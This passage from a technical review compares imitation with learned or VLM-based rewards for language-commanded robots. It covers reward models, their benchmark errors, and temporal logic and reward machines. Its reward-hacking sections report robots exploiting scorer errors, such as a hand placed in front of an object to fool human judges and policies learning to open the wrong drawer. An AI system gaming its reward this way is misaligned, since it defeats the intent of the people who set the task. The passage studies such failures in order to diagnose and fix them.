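| Cloned policy | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| LC-RL, adapted to use AIRL | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| AGILE | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| AIRL without the goal generator | 44.9% | 30.8% |
| AIRL with the goal generator | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| The same, after practice in the new buildings | – | 49.1% |

For the last row, the robot practised in the new buildings without any human instructions. A policy that ignored commands first produced plausible routes through them, and the generator wrote instructions for 15,000 of these routes. The system then trained on these routes and practised for a million steps. The same procedure with random routes reached only 34.7%, so the routes had to be plausible.

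Zhou and Small take the results as evidence that IRL works better than cloning, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Without the goal generator, AIRL scored 0.4 points higher than cloning in familiar buildings and 0.8 points higher in new ones, and each score varied by about one point between runs. The larger gains came from extra instructions and practice, which the cloned policy did not get. A cloned policy could also train on generated instructions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of more data.

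It also measured a different kind of transfer than in 2019, when the planner used the reward to find new actions in each new house. Here, the 35.7% comes from a policy that had trained alongside the reward and then acted in the new buildings without further learning. Only the 49.1% result involved using a reward in the new buildings. The low score for LC-RL is also weak evidence about the original method, since this version had no exact planner. It differed from plain AIRL mainly in lacking attention, a mechanism that picks out the words relevant to the robot's current view, and this alone lowered its score by nine points in new buildings.

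The same paper lists a navigation policy, published by Hao Tan, Licheng Yu and Mohit Bansal in 2019, that scored 64.5% in the new buildings. Zhou and Small treat this as an upper limit because the policy's training used information that theirs did not, such as the best action at any point and routes between any two places. They add that without this information it would be equivalent to their cloned policy. So a policy trained with enough information about the right actions could transfer better than any of the IRL systems in the table. Qwen-VLA, a more recent VLA, followed route directions in nearly 60% of runs in new simulated buildings, though its tests are not directly comparable.

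### Newer comparisons on robot arms

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2019 test with current models by comparing a VLA and a modern reward model in the same unfamiliar houses. The closest comparisons use robot arms at a table, and their rewards don't come from IRL.

An earlier study of this kind dealt with one objection to the 2019 test, that the planner was given a map. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on the same recordings. One was a classifier that compared the first and current images to detect whether a command such as "open the drawer" had been carried out. The other predicted what the camera would show after a series of actions. The robot generated many possible series of actions, scored the predicted images and carried out the best series.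 In simulation it succeeded in 56% of attempts, and Nair and colleagues report that it outperformed a policy cloned from the same recordings by more than 25%.

Much of that lead comes from the recordings, which showed 50,000 episodes of a robot moving at random. Random motion is about the worst material for a method that copies actions, but a classifier can still learn from it, because a drawer that opens by accident is a good example of an open drawer. The test shows that learning a reward can make better use of poor data. It doesn't show that this approach transfers better to new places, because the robot was tested in the scene where it had trained.

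Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, came closer to testing transfer, with tasks that needed new movements. They trained a reward model to estimate a robot's progress on a command from video. After practising eight new simulated tasks with this reward for 100,000 steps each, a robot had a success rate of 79%, while the starting policy without practice scored close to zero. A robot that practised for just as long with a reward only for success also stayed close to zero, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. This suggests that a learned reward can provide the guidance that DQN lacked in 2019, without needing a map to calculate it.

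On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person had to reset the table between attempts and tell the robot when it had succeeded. The method didn't help a policy that confidently did the wrong task, because unlearning that behavior took too long.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with copying demonstrations by training the same VLA, OpenVLA, to pick up objects and place them in containers. With copying, success stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations. RL reached a similar level in the training conditions and did 42.6% better with new objects and tables. RL helped most when the robot or the objects started in new positions or an object moved during the task, and made little difference when only the appearance of the scene changed. The robot trained by RL had learned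 to recover from failed grasps, which the demonstrations never showed.

This result supports learning from a reward, but not turning language into one. The simulator had data identifying the correct object and gave a reward of 0.1 for holding it and 1 for placing it. The trained policy mapped commands directly to actions, so this is still action grounding. More recent papers accept the main finding. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) summarises several studies in which RL improved on copying and could help in unfamiliar conditions, while *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the RL training required far more resources.

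*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a current direct comparison. The researchers added many rewordings of each command to a set of robot recordings. They then compared using this data to train the policy π0 further with using it to train a separate model that scores how well a proposed movement fits the image and the command. With the scoring model, the robot rewords the command eight times, has π0 propose five movements for each version, and chooses among them by score.

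They tested both on deliberately awkward commands in simulation. Plain π0 succeeded in 41.5% of attempts on familiar tasks and 29.7% in unfamiliar scenes with extra objects. The scoring model beat the further-trained policy by 15 points on the familiar tasks and 12 in the unfamiliar scenes, and needed much less computing power to train. The two worked best together, with 65.5% and 62.0%. (The paper's abstract gives larger gains of 22% and 13%, which match the lead of the combined system.)

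This supports the idea that judging whether an action fits a command is easier to learn than producing the action. But the scoring model rates only the next short movement. It doesn't estimate where that movement will lead and can't plan a route through a house, so it is not a full reward function. It can also choose only among the movements the policy proposes. When Kwok and colleagues added it to π0.5 on three harder tasks, success at cleaning a pan rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. In block stacking, where π0.5 never succeeded by itself, success rose only to 0.7%.

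## Can a pretrained model supply the reward without inverse reinforcement learning?

The reward models in these newer comparisons don't use IRL. A large pretrained model has already learned from the web what most commands refer to, so engineers can use it to score the robot instead of inferring each goal from demonstrations. This works well enough to train real robots. But a robot trained to get a high score is also trained on the model's scoring errors, and the usual tests miss some of the worst ones.

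### Matching the image to the command

The simplest substitute uses a model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length, and the two lists are similar when the sentence describes the image. The reward is the similarity between the camera image o and the command ℓ:

r(o, ℓ) = f(o) · g(ℓ) / (|f(o)| |g(ℓ)|)

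Here f is the part of the network that processes images and g is the part that processes text. The reward is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. This method needs no demonstrations, robot data or dynamics.

Scoring each image by its similarity to the command assumes that one image is enough to tell whether the task is done. For "put the mug in the sink", an image of a gripper holding the mug just above the sink may match the words almost as well as an image of the finished task. For "open the drawer and close it again", the images before and after the task can be identical. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress rewards that the similarity scores are also uncalibrated, so engineers often have to rescale or threshold them before RL can use them.

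### Asking a model how far the robot has got

Generative Value Learning (GVL) prompts a VLM to estimate how complete a task is in each frame of a robot video, because a yes-or-no answer about whether the robot has finished gives it little guidance during the task. GVL shuffles the frames before prompting the VLM, since a model that receives them in order can give plausible estimates just by counting upwards.

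GVL assumes that the model can express what it has recognised as an accurate number. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that open models are often bad at this even when they understand the video. Their method shows the model the video so far, together with a statement that the robot in it completes the task. The reward is based on the probability that the model's next word would be "True":

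rₜ = log p("True" | o₁, …, oₜ, ℓ)

The reward is computed from this probability, so the model doesn't have to generate a number as text. If the probability rises from 1% to 50% as a drawer slides open, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on demonstrations from 33 robot datasets. They used value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the frames in time. A VOC of 1 means the score rises throughout the video. With an open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, GVL scored 0.22 and TOPReward scored 0.87. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL scored 0.57 and TOPReward scored 0.43, possibly because Google's interface requires the question to be in a chat format.

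VOC is a weak test of a reward, because a reward that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score on every successful demonstration, whatever the command. Chen and colleagues make a similar point, so they also scored each finished video against commands for other tasks and found that their reward does depend on the command.

### RoboReward: training on made-up failures

Engineers can also train a VLM specifically to score robots. But most robot recordings show successes, and a model trained only on those can get a low error by giving everything full marks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) addresses this by turning recordings of successes into examples of failure in two ways.

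They kept each video but changed the command. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini described the video and planned a set of near misses, a small language model wrote them as commands, and GPT-5 mini rejected the inconsistent ones.

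They also kept the instruction the same but cut the video short. A recording that stops while the pepper is still in the gripper shows the robot making progress without finishing.

Each example has a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | State at the end of the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the command has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are not met |
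| 4 | Only one minor requirement is not met |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

The choice of scale came from an experiment on three simulated tasks. Robots learned almost as quickly from a trained model's progress scores as from the true reward, but much more slowly from a trained model that only judged success or failure. Five levels worked as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to apply consistently. In the same simulations, robots trained with more accurate reward models performed better, with a correlation of 0.83.

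The training set had 45,072 episode-score pairs. Most came from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of demonstrations by many kinds of robot. Another 7,337 came from RoboArena, where people had scored robots' real attempts, including natural failures. Lee and colleagues used this data to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 other episodes, each with a score that a person had checked. None of the task descriptions in the test appeared in the training data.

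The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. A model that gives a 4 to a perfect attempt has an error of 1 on that episode.

| Model | Mean error, all datasets | Mean error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
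| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained to reason about robots, came eleventh. Accuracy also varied greatly between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set where two arms handled a towel.

Without the made-up failures, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. With swapped instructions but no shortened videos, it was 1.075. Part of this effect arises because the test contains made-up failures of the same kinds. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the 4B model did just as well without the made-up ones (0.797 against 0.806). Lee and colleagues still consider them necessary for a model that has to work with many types of robot, because RoboArena covers only one. The results support this only to the extent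 that made-up failures resemble the real failures of other robots.

GPT-5 mini's second place may also overstate its ability, since it helped write and check the made-up examples. On RoboArena it did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

### Training a real robot with RoboReward

Lee and colleagues then used these scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to it. The arm started with a policy cloned from demonstrations. RL adjusted the random noise from which the policy generates its movements, and the only reward came at the end of each attempt. The arm practised for 6,000 steps per task, or at least 85 attempts. The policy received its goal as an image, so only the reward model had to understand the command.

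| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts. With the monkey, RoboReward's eight-attempt lead over Gemini is unlikely to be luck, but the five-attempt gap between RoboReward and a human judge could be. The experiment shows that a pretrained model with some extra training can replace much of the human scoring on short tasks, at least when the robot already succeeds occasionally.

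### Learning from comparisons

Real failures are hard to score. If a robot picks up a cup, drops it and picks it up again, people may disagree about how much progress it has made, but they can easily agree that a successful attempt was better. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. Its dataset has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

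Robometer's loss has three parts, which training minimises together:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

The progress part uses successful demonstrations and assumes that frame t of T has a progress of t/T. The success part trains the model to recognise the moment when the task is complete. For the preference part, the model compares two videos and gives a probability q that the first follows the command better. If it does, the loss is −log q. Otherwise it is −log(1 − q). The pairs come from three sources:

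- A success and a failure with the same command, or two attempts with different known progress. The one that got further is better.
- Two videos with different commands. The model receives only one of the commands, and the video that belongs to it is better. The other video also gets a progress of zero, so that doing the wrong task well earns nothing.
- A successful video and a copy with part of it played backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

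The assumption about progress is convenient but crude. If the demonstrator pauses from the fourth to the eighth second of a 12-second video, the target still rises from 0.33 to 0.67. The comparisons don't correct this directly, but they train the model to rank whole attempts against each other. Liang and colleagues report that the resulting model was 32% better than earlier models at telling successful attempts from worse ones.

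### Learning from successes alone

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, avoid both failures and progress scores. Their model predicts what should happen next. From the command and the last few images, it predicts how a compressed version of the image would change over the next half-second if the robot were succeeding. The reward compares this predicted change, v, with the actual change, u:

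r = m cos(u, v) − 0.3(1 − m), where m = exp(−|log(|u| / |v|)|)

The cosine is 1 if the scene changed in the predicted direction and −1 if it changed in the opposite direction. The factor m is 1 if the change was as large as predicted and falls otherwise. A robot that moves a cup the right way but half as far gets 0.35, one that moves it the wrong way at full speed gets −1, and one that stands still gets about −0.3.

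Progress models score how finished the scene looks, while Dream2Reward scores whether the scene is changing as predicted. If the robot drops the cup right next to the sink, the scene may still look nearly finished, but the fall doesn't match the prediction. Dream2Reward assumes that successful demonstrations show what a good next step looks like, so a robot that takes a correct but unusual route could get a low score.

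On 400 recordings of a real robot, Dream2Reward gave a randomly chosen success a higher average score than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time, about the same as Robometer's 93%. Without the command, Dream2Reward's figure fell to 80%.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward function as a short program. Two systems from 2023 made this approach well known. In Google's Language to Rewards, a language model turns the command into reward code, and a planner works out the movements. In Nvidia's Eureka, it writes several reward functions, robots train on them in simulation, and the model uses the results to write better ones. For "open the drawer", the code might compute

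reward = 10 × (how far the drawer is open) − (distance from the gripper to the handle)

With distances in metres, a gripper 30 cm from a closed drawer gets a reward of −0.3. If it is holding the handle and the drawer is open by 20 cm, it gets 2. The second term guides the robot to the handle before the drawer has moved. People can read such a function and correct it, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network.

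The program needs a variable for how far the drawer is open. A simulator provides one, but in a real kitchen somebody has to add a sensor or a vision system that can estimate it. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the approach most practical in simulators and specially equipped workplaces. Early IRL systems could not learn a task like "wipe up the spill" until somebody had written a test for spills. A language model can now write that test, but the robot still has to measure how much liquid is left.

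### Have newer models overtaken RoboReward?

At least two pretrained models have supplied the reward without inverse reinforcement learning. In October, *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) presented a set of Nvidia models for labelling robot recordings and compared its reward model with recent general-purpose models on the RoboReward test.

| Model | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Flora | 0.400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 |
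| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.871 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 |

Flora beats GPT-6 Astra because it scores partly completed tasks more accurately. When a robot had to knock a bottle off a table but only toppled it, Flora gave the correct score of 3 and Astra gave 1. RoboReward still beat most of the newer general-purpose models, though it is much smaller than the largest of them.

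RoboReward 8B's exact position is uncertain, because Leng and colleagues took its score from the original paper, and other teams have measured very different errors for it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports an error of 1.11 when the model gave whole-number scores, and 0.72 when *LLM-as-a-Verifier*'s own method was used to extract a continuous score. On the RoboArena episodes, *Robo2Process* (2026) reports 0.996, while Lee and colleagues found 0.768. The difference between 0.665 and 1.11 for the same model is larger than the gap between RoboReward and Flora. The comparison between Flora and Astra is more reliable, because the same team ran both with the same instructions.

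Scoring a whole attempt is also easier than finding the moment it went wrong. Leng and colleagues tested how well models find failures in 40 recordings of two-armed robots, in which people had labelled each half-second step as normal, clumsy or a failure. Flora found 53% of the failure steps. No other model found more than 12%, and GPT-6 Astra found none. But Flora also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. If 50 of 1,000 steps were failures and the rest were normal, it would find about 27 of the failures and mislabel about 100 normal steps. Flora also uses later frames to judge earlier ones, so its labels suit recorded data better than live control.

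### What happens when a robot trains on the score

A scoring error that hardly matters in a test can ruin training, because RL strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score. This problem, called reward hacking, can also occur with human judges. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle.

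VLMs also misjudge attempts without any such trick. In one of Lee and colleagues' real-robot recordings, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the attempt 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It also gave a 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel, and only a 2 to one that had opened the drawer. RoboReward makes similar mistakes. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) shows an attempt whose correct score was 1, but the 4B model gave it a 4 and the 8B model gave it a 5.

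False successes do the most damage when real ones are rare. Suppose a scorer recognises every real success but also accepts 2% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, about 2 of the other 95 also get a reward, so more than a quarter of its rewards are for failures. If it never succeeds, RL can learn only from rewards given for failures.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows this on a simulated nut-assembly task. As the robot trained on a VLM's judgement, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. To fix this, the paper uses demonstrations to improve the instructions in the VLM's prompt.

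*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. Its robots started with random movements on 40 tasks, and their only reward was a model's score. They succeeded at least half the time on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the scorer and on 5 with Gemini. With RoboReward or Robometer, they failed on almost all tasks except a few in one simulator. RoboReward had worked much better on the real arm that started from a cloned policy, perhaps because that arm already had some successes to build on.

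Schroeder and colleagues compared predicted success with true success to find out why the robots failed. With GPT-5 and Gemini, predicted success was usually high and true success low, which indicates reward hacking. The models missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave partial credit when objects were merely close together or lined up.

Their own model, SOLE-R1, reached 50% on 24 tasks. It writes a short explanation of what has changed before each score. The researchers trained it on many imperfect attempts, which they made by adding random movements to simulated demonstrations and reversing parts of real videos. When it failed, its scores were more often low, or too flat and noisy to learn from. A version trained only on expert demonstrations, with simple reversals, led to much more reward hacking.

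This seems to conflict with Dream2Reward, which trains on successes alone and still resists hacking. The difference is probably that SOLE-R1 estimates how far the task has got, so it has to learn that a scene can look nearly finished when it isn't, while Dream2Reward scores each change in the scene. Zhang and colleagues tested Dream2Reward by training simulated robots to close a drawer and a microwave. Robots trained with Dream2Reward mastered both tasks, while those trained with a progress model called Robo-Dopamine learned neither. In the fifth of test points with the highest predicted rewards on the microwave task, true success was 100% with Dream2Reward and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine. Two tasks are too few to show that the method resists hacking in general.

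### Progress that the robot undoes

A reward for progress has to be subtracted when the robot undoes its work, as with the simple hints for reaching the fruit bowl. Otherwise, the robot may keep picking up a cup and dropping it. This works only if the model's score falls when progress is lost. A model that has learned to score later frames higher may keep raising its score after the cup has dropped.

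Models usually learn about lost progress from reversed videos, but a cup being dropped doesn't look like a reversed video of someone picking it up. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, recorded real mistakes instead. Their dataset has 3,156 episodes in which a robot handles parcels or scans medicine bottles, with labels for errors such as dropped objects and empty grasps. All the episodes end in success, so those with errors also show how the robot recovered.

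During an error, the target progress falls at the same rate it had been rising, but never below zero. If progress was rising by 0.1 per second and had reached 0.4 when a two-second error began, the target falls to 0.2 and then rises again.

Wang and colleagues also deal with scenes that look alike at different stages, such as the start and end of the parcel task, when the robot is in the same pose. A model that can't distinguish progress of 0 from progress of 1 might predict the average, 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. Their model keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each level of progress. It then selects the likely level closest to its last estimate, so its estimate can fall after a real setback without jumping between stages. The model was more accurate than SARM, an earlier progress model, but both the dataset and the model cover only two tasks.

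### When success and failure rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) shows that a reward model can teach a robot to use the wrong object even when the model separates successes from failures and the robot succeeds more often after training. Engineers usually trust a reward model that passes these two checks.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of three or more, but it sometimes opened the upper one instead. The robot was trained with Robometer, with RoboReward 8B, and with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

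| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer had looked accurate before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

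A simplified model of RL explains the result. If training raises the average reward but a penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, the best new policy changes the share of each outcome c according to

new share of c ∝ old share of c × exp(k r_c)

Here r_c is the outcome's reward, and k is larger when the penalty is weaker. (Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same exponential to relate rewards to behaviour.) The effect is easy to calculate from the average scores that Robometer gave before training, with k = 2:

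| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failures | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

The right drawer scores higher than the wrong one, but both score far above the other failures, so both become more common and the other failures become rarer. The simulated robot ended up close to these figures, at about 27% for the right drawer and 25% for the wrong one.

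The same thing happened when the simulation-trained policies ran on a real arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of attempts after training with Robometer, but were 10% after training with the simulator's record. Success was about the same with both rewards, so tracking only the success rate would have missed the difference.

The cause is a failure of language grounding. When Luo and colleagues changed the command to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Like the policies that ignored changed commands, it recognised the type of task but not which object the command named. Its training already included videos paired with the wrong command, but Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on a different object in the same scene.

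They also propose a check before training. Engineers run the untrained robot a few hundred times, label the attempts that failed because it chose the wrong object, and compare the average score of these failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If the failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine cases they tried, including seven where they made the prediction in advance. In one case, the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, and the share of attempts in which it stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%, as predicted.

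Their fix changes the images that the reward model scores. After each attempt in simulation, the system puts every object the command doesn't mention back where it started and renders the images again. A robot that opened the wrong drawer now appears to have done nothing. Decoy stacking fell to zero, and success at stacking the red cube rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures fell to 11%, and success stayed about the same. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any object the command didn't mention had moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the neighbouring drawers.

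The repair depends on a simulator that can move the objects back and render the scene again. Engineers can still run the check for a robot that practises in a real kitchen, but somebody has to watch the videos and label which object the robot used.

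## Which commands suit actions, and which suit rewards?

Reward functions suit commands that name a result, such as "take the chair to the green room", but are an awkward way to represent commands that name movements, such as "go three steps south, then two steps west". Many everyday commands don't fit neatly into either group, because they contain words such as "then", "until" and "never", or because the speaker leaves part of the meaning unsaid.

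### Goals and movements

Suppose the robot is on its way to the chair when somebody moves it. A reward function that gives 1 when the chair is in the green room is still correct, so a planner can compute a new route from the chair's new position. A fixed list of moves would take the robot to the place where the chair used to be. (A policy that checks its camera at every step might also adapt, if its training covered such cases.)

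With the movement command, this flexibility is a disadvantage. The obvious reward function gives the robot 1 for reaching the square three south and two west of the start, but the robot could then go west first or take a detour around the room. The speaker may not mind, or may be steering the robot around a wet patch on the floor. To reward only the exact sequence, engineers need a separate reward function for it. With four directions and one to five steps at a time, there are 20 single movements, 400 sequences of two and 8,000 sequences of three.

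### A system that chooses for each command

In 2017, Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues built a system that picks the representation to suit the command, which they describe in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*. DRAGGN stands for Deep Recurrent Action/Goal Grounding Network. It translates every command into a function and an argument:

| Command | Function | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| "Go up three spaces" | goUp | 3 |
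| "Go to the red room" | agentInRoom | the room is red |
| "Put the block in the green room" | blockInRoom | the room is green |

The network picks from six functions, one for each of the four directions and two for goals. If it picks a direction, the robot makes the moves. If it picks a goal, a lookup table finds the room of the right colour, and the completed function becomes a reward function for a planner.

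Karamcheti and colleagues tried two versions. The joint model condenses the command into one list of numbers and predicts both the function and the argument from it. The independent model uses one network for the function and another for the argument. The researchers compared both models with an earlier single network by Arumugam and colleagues, which treats every combination of function and argument, such as "goUp 3", as a separate answer.

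The models were trained on 2,660 movement phrases and 693 goal commands that people had written for the coloured rooms of Cleanup World. A further test used new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model trained on "up three" and "down four" might have to interpret "up four".

| Model | Movement commands | Goal commands | Unseen movement combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single network | 95.8% | 87.2% | 0% |
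| Joint model | 96.6% | 87.9% | 20.2% |
| Independent model | 97.0% | 84.9% | 97.0% |

The single network scored zero on new combinations because "goUp 4" was not among its possible answers. The joint model could give that answer but usually gave combinations from its training data instead, and its score varied widely between training runs. The independent model scored lower than the joint model on goals, but the test had only 86 goal commands, so the gap is two or three commands and may not mean much.

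These figures measure how often the system chose the right function and argument, which is a narrow form of understanding. The test used the same small grid world as the training. Karamcheti and colleagues listed the possible rewards and actions in advance, so the system could combine "up" with "four" but could not learn to wipe a table. They also assumed that each command was either a goal or a movement, never a mix. Experts had to split commands such as "down three paces, then up two paces" into single movements first, because none of the models could handle the whole sentence.

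Karamcheti and colleagues give "go to the blue room, but avoid going through the red hallway" as a command that fits neither of their categories, because it names a goal but also restricts the route.

### What a reward over single states cannot express

The rewards so far have mostly been Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on what happened before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can represent. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markov reward.

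One of their examples resembles this task. A robot passes through two doorways and must turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. It reaches the second doorway whichever way it turns at the first. Let the rewards for turning left and right be a and b at the first doorway, and c and d at the second.

| Turns | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | a + d | Yes |
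| Right, left | b + c | Yes |
| Left, left | a + c | No |
| Right, right | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four numbers can therefore make both acceptable totals higher than both unacceptable ones. A discount doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor in every row. The problem arises because the correct turn at the second doorway depends on the first turn, which the state doesn't include. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for the same reason if the state is only the robot's position.

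Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward in a small, known environment, or showing that none exists. They found that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, which limits the claim that rewards transfer well.

### Adding memory

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these results apply to rewards that are Markov in the environment's own states. Engineers can avoid many of the limits by adding a record of the relevant history to the state.

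The command "visit the kitchen, then return" requires a robot that starts in a hall to travel the corridor between the hall and the kitchen in both directions. In the corridor, the robot should head for the kitchen if it hasn't been there yet and for the hall if it has. No reward can teach a policy based only on the robot's position to do both.

The missing information is whether the robot has visited the kitchen. A reward machine stores this kind of information. It is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. This command needs three stages:

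1. Not visited. When the robot reaches the kitchen, move to stage 2, with no reward.
2. Visited. When the robot reaches the hall, move to stage 3, with a reward of 10.
3. Finished.

The planner now treats the position and the stage together as the state. With a discount of 0.99, working backwards from the reward gives these values:

| Position | Stage | Value | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Not visited | 9.70 | To the corridor |
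| Corridor | Not visited | 9.80 | To the kitchen |
| Kitchen | Visited | 9.90 | To the corridor |
| Corridor | Visited | 10 | To the hall |

The corridor appears twice, with a different best move each time. The reward depends on the robot's history, but it is Markov in the combined state, so ordinary planning and RL still work.

A reward machine could also represent "three steps south, then two west", with a new stage after each correct step. But only one sequence of moves would earn the reward, leaving the planner nothing to decide, so using a reward brings little benefit for such commands.

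### Writing "then", "until" and "never" as logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact way to write such tasks, and software can convert its formulas into diagrams like the one above. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: F means "at some point", G means "always" and U means "until". The symbol ∧ means "and", while ¬ means "not".

| Command | Formula |
|---|---|
| "Visit the kitchen, then return to the hall" | F(kitchen ∧ F hall) |
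| "Go to the shop, but only after the bank" | F shop ∧ (¬shop U bank) |
| "Go to the blue room, but avoid the red hallway" | F blue ∧ G ¬red |
| "Wait in the hall until the guest arrives" | hall U guest |

A Markov reward can approximate "avoid the red hallway" with a penalty for being there, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. If reaching the blue room gives a reward of 10 and the penalty is 5, a robot with no other route will go through the hallway. A planner that uses the formula can instead report that the task is impossible.

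Researchers have been training translators from English to LTL for years. *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (2019) used 810 commands from 120 crowdworkers, covering 27 formulas. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented Lang2LTL, a system that works in places it had no training data for. It first replaces place names with letters, so it only has to translate commands like "go to A, but only after visiting B". It then matches each letter to a landmark on a map. In 21 new cities, it produced the right formula for 82% of commands.

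Liu and colleagues also ran Lang2LTL on a four-legged robot in two mapped indoor spaces. They report 52 commands that it interpreted correctly, including 12 impossible ones, for which the planner stopped the robot. They also mention failures caused by wrong translations, so the 52 is not a success rate. A system that turned the same 52 commands into Python code produced acceptable behaviour for 23 and did not explicitly recognise the impossible ones, but it handled reworded commands better.

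Translating commands into temporal logic no longer needs a large model. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replaced text generation with multiple-choice questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never go. Their translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, and on one benchmark it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best language model they fine-tuned. Its output is always a valid formula, but, as they note, a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. For example, "hall U guest" requires the guest to arrive eventually, which the speaker may not have meant to require. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that a planner guarantees correctness only relative to the translated formula, the objects matched to its terms and the model of the robot's actions.

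### Checking each stage from images

A reward machine also needs to detect events such as "the robot is in the kitchen". Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, have a language model write the reward machine and a VLM check the images for each event. Because the VLM makes mistakes, the system keeps a probability for each stage instead of committing to one. They compared it with a policy trained on GVL's progress scores for the whole command, and with a cloned policy. These are the success rates for four simulated tasks:

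| Command | Reward machine | GVL | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one | 100% | 31% | 22% |
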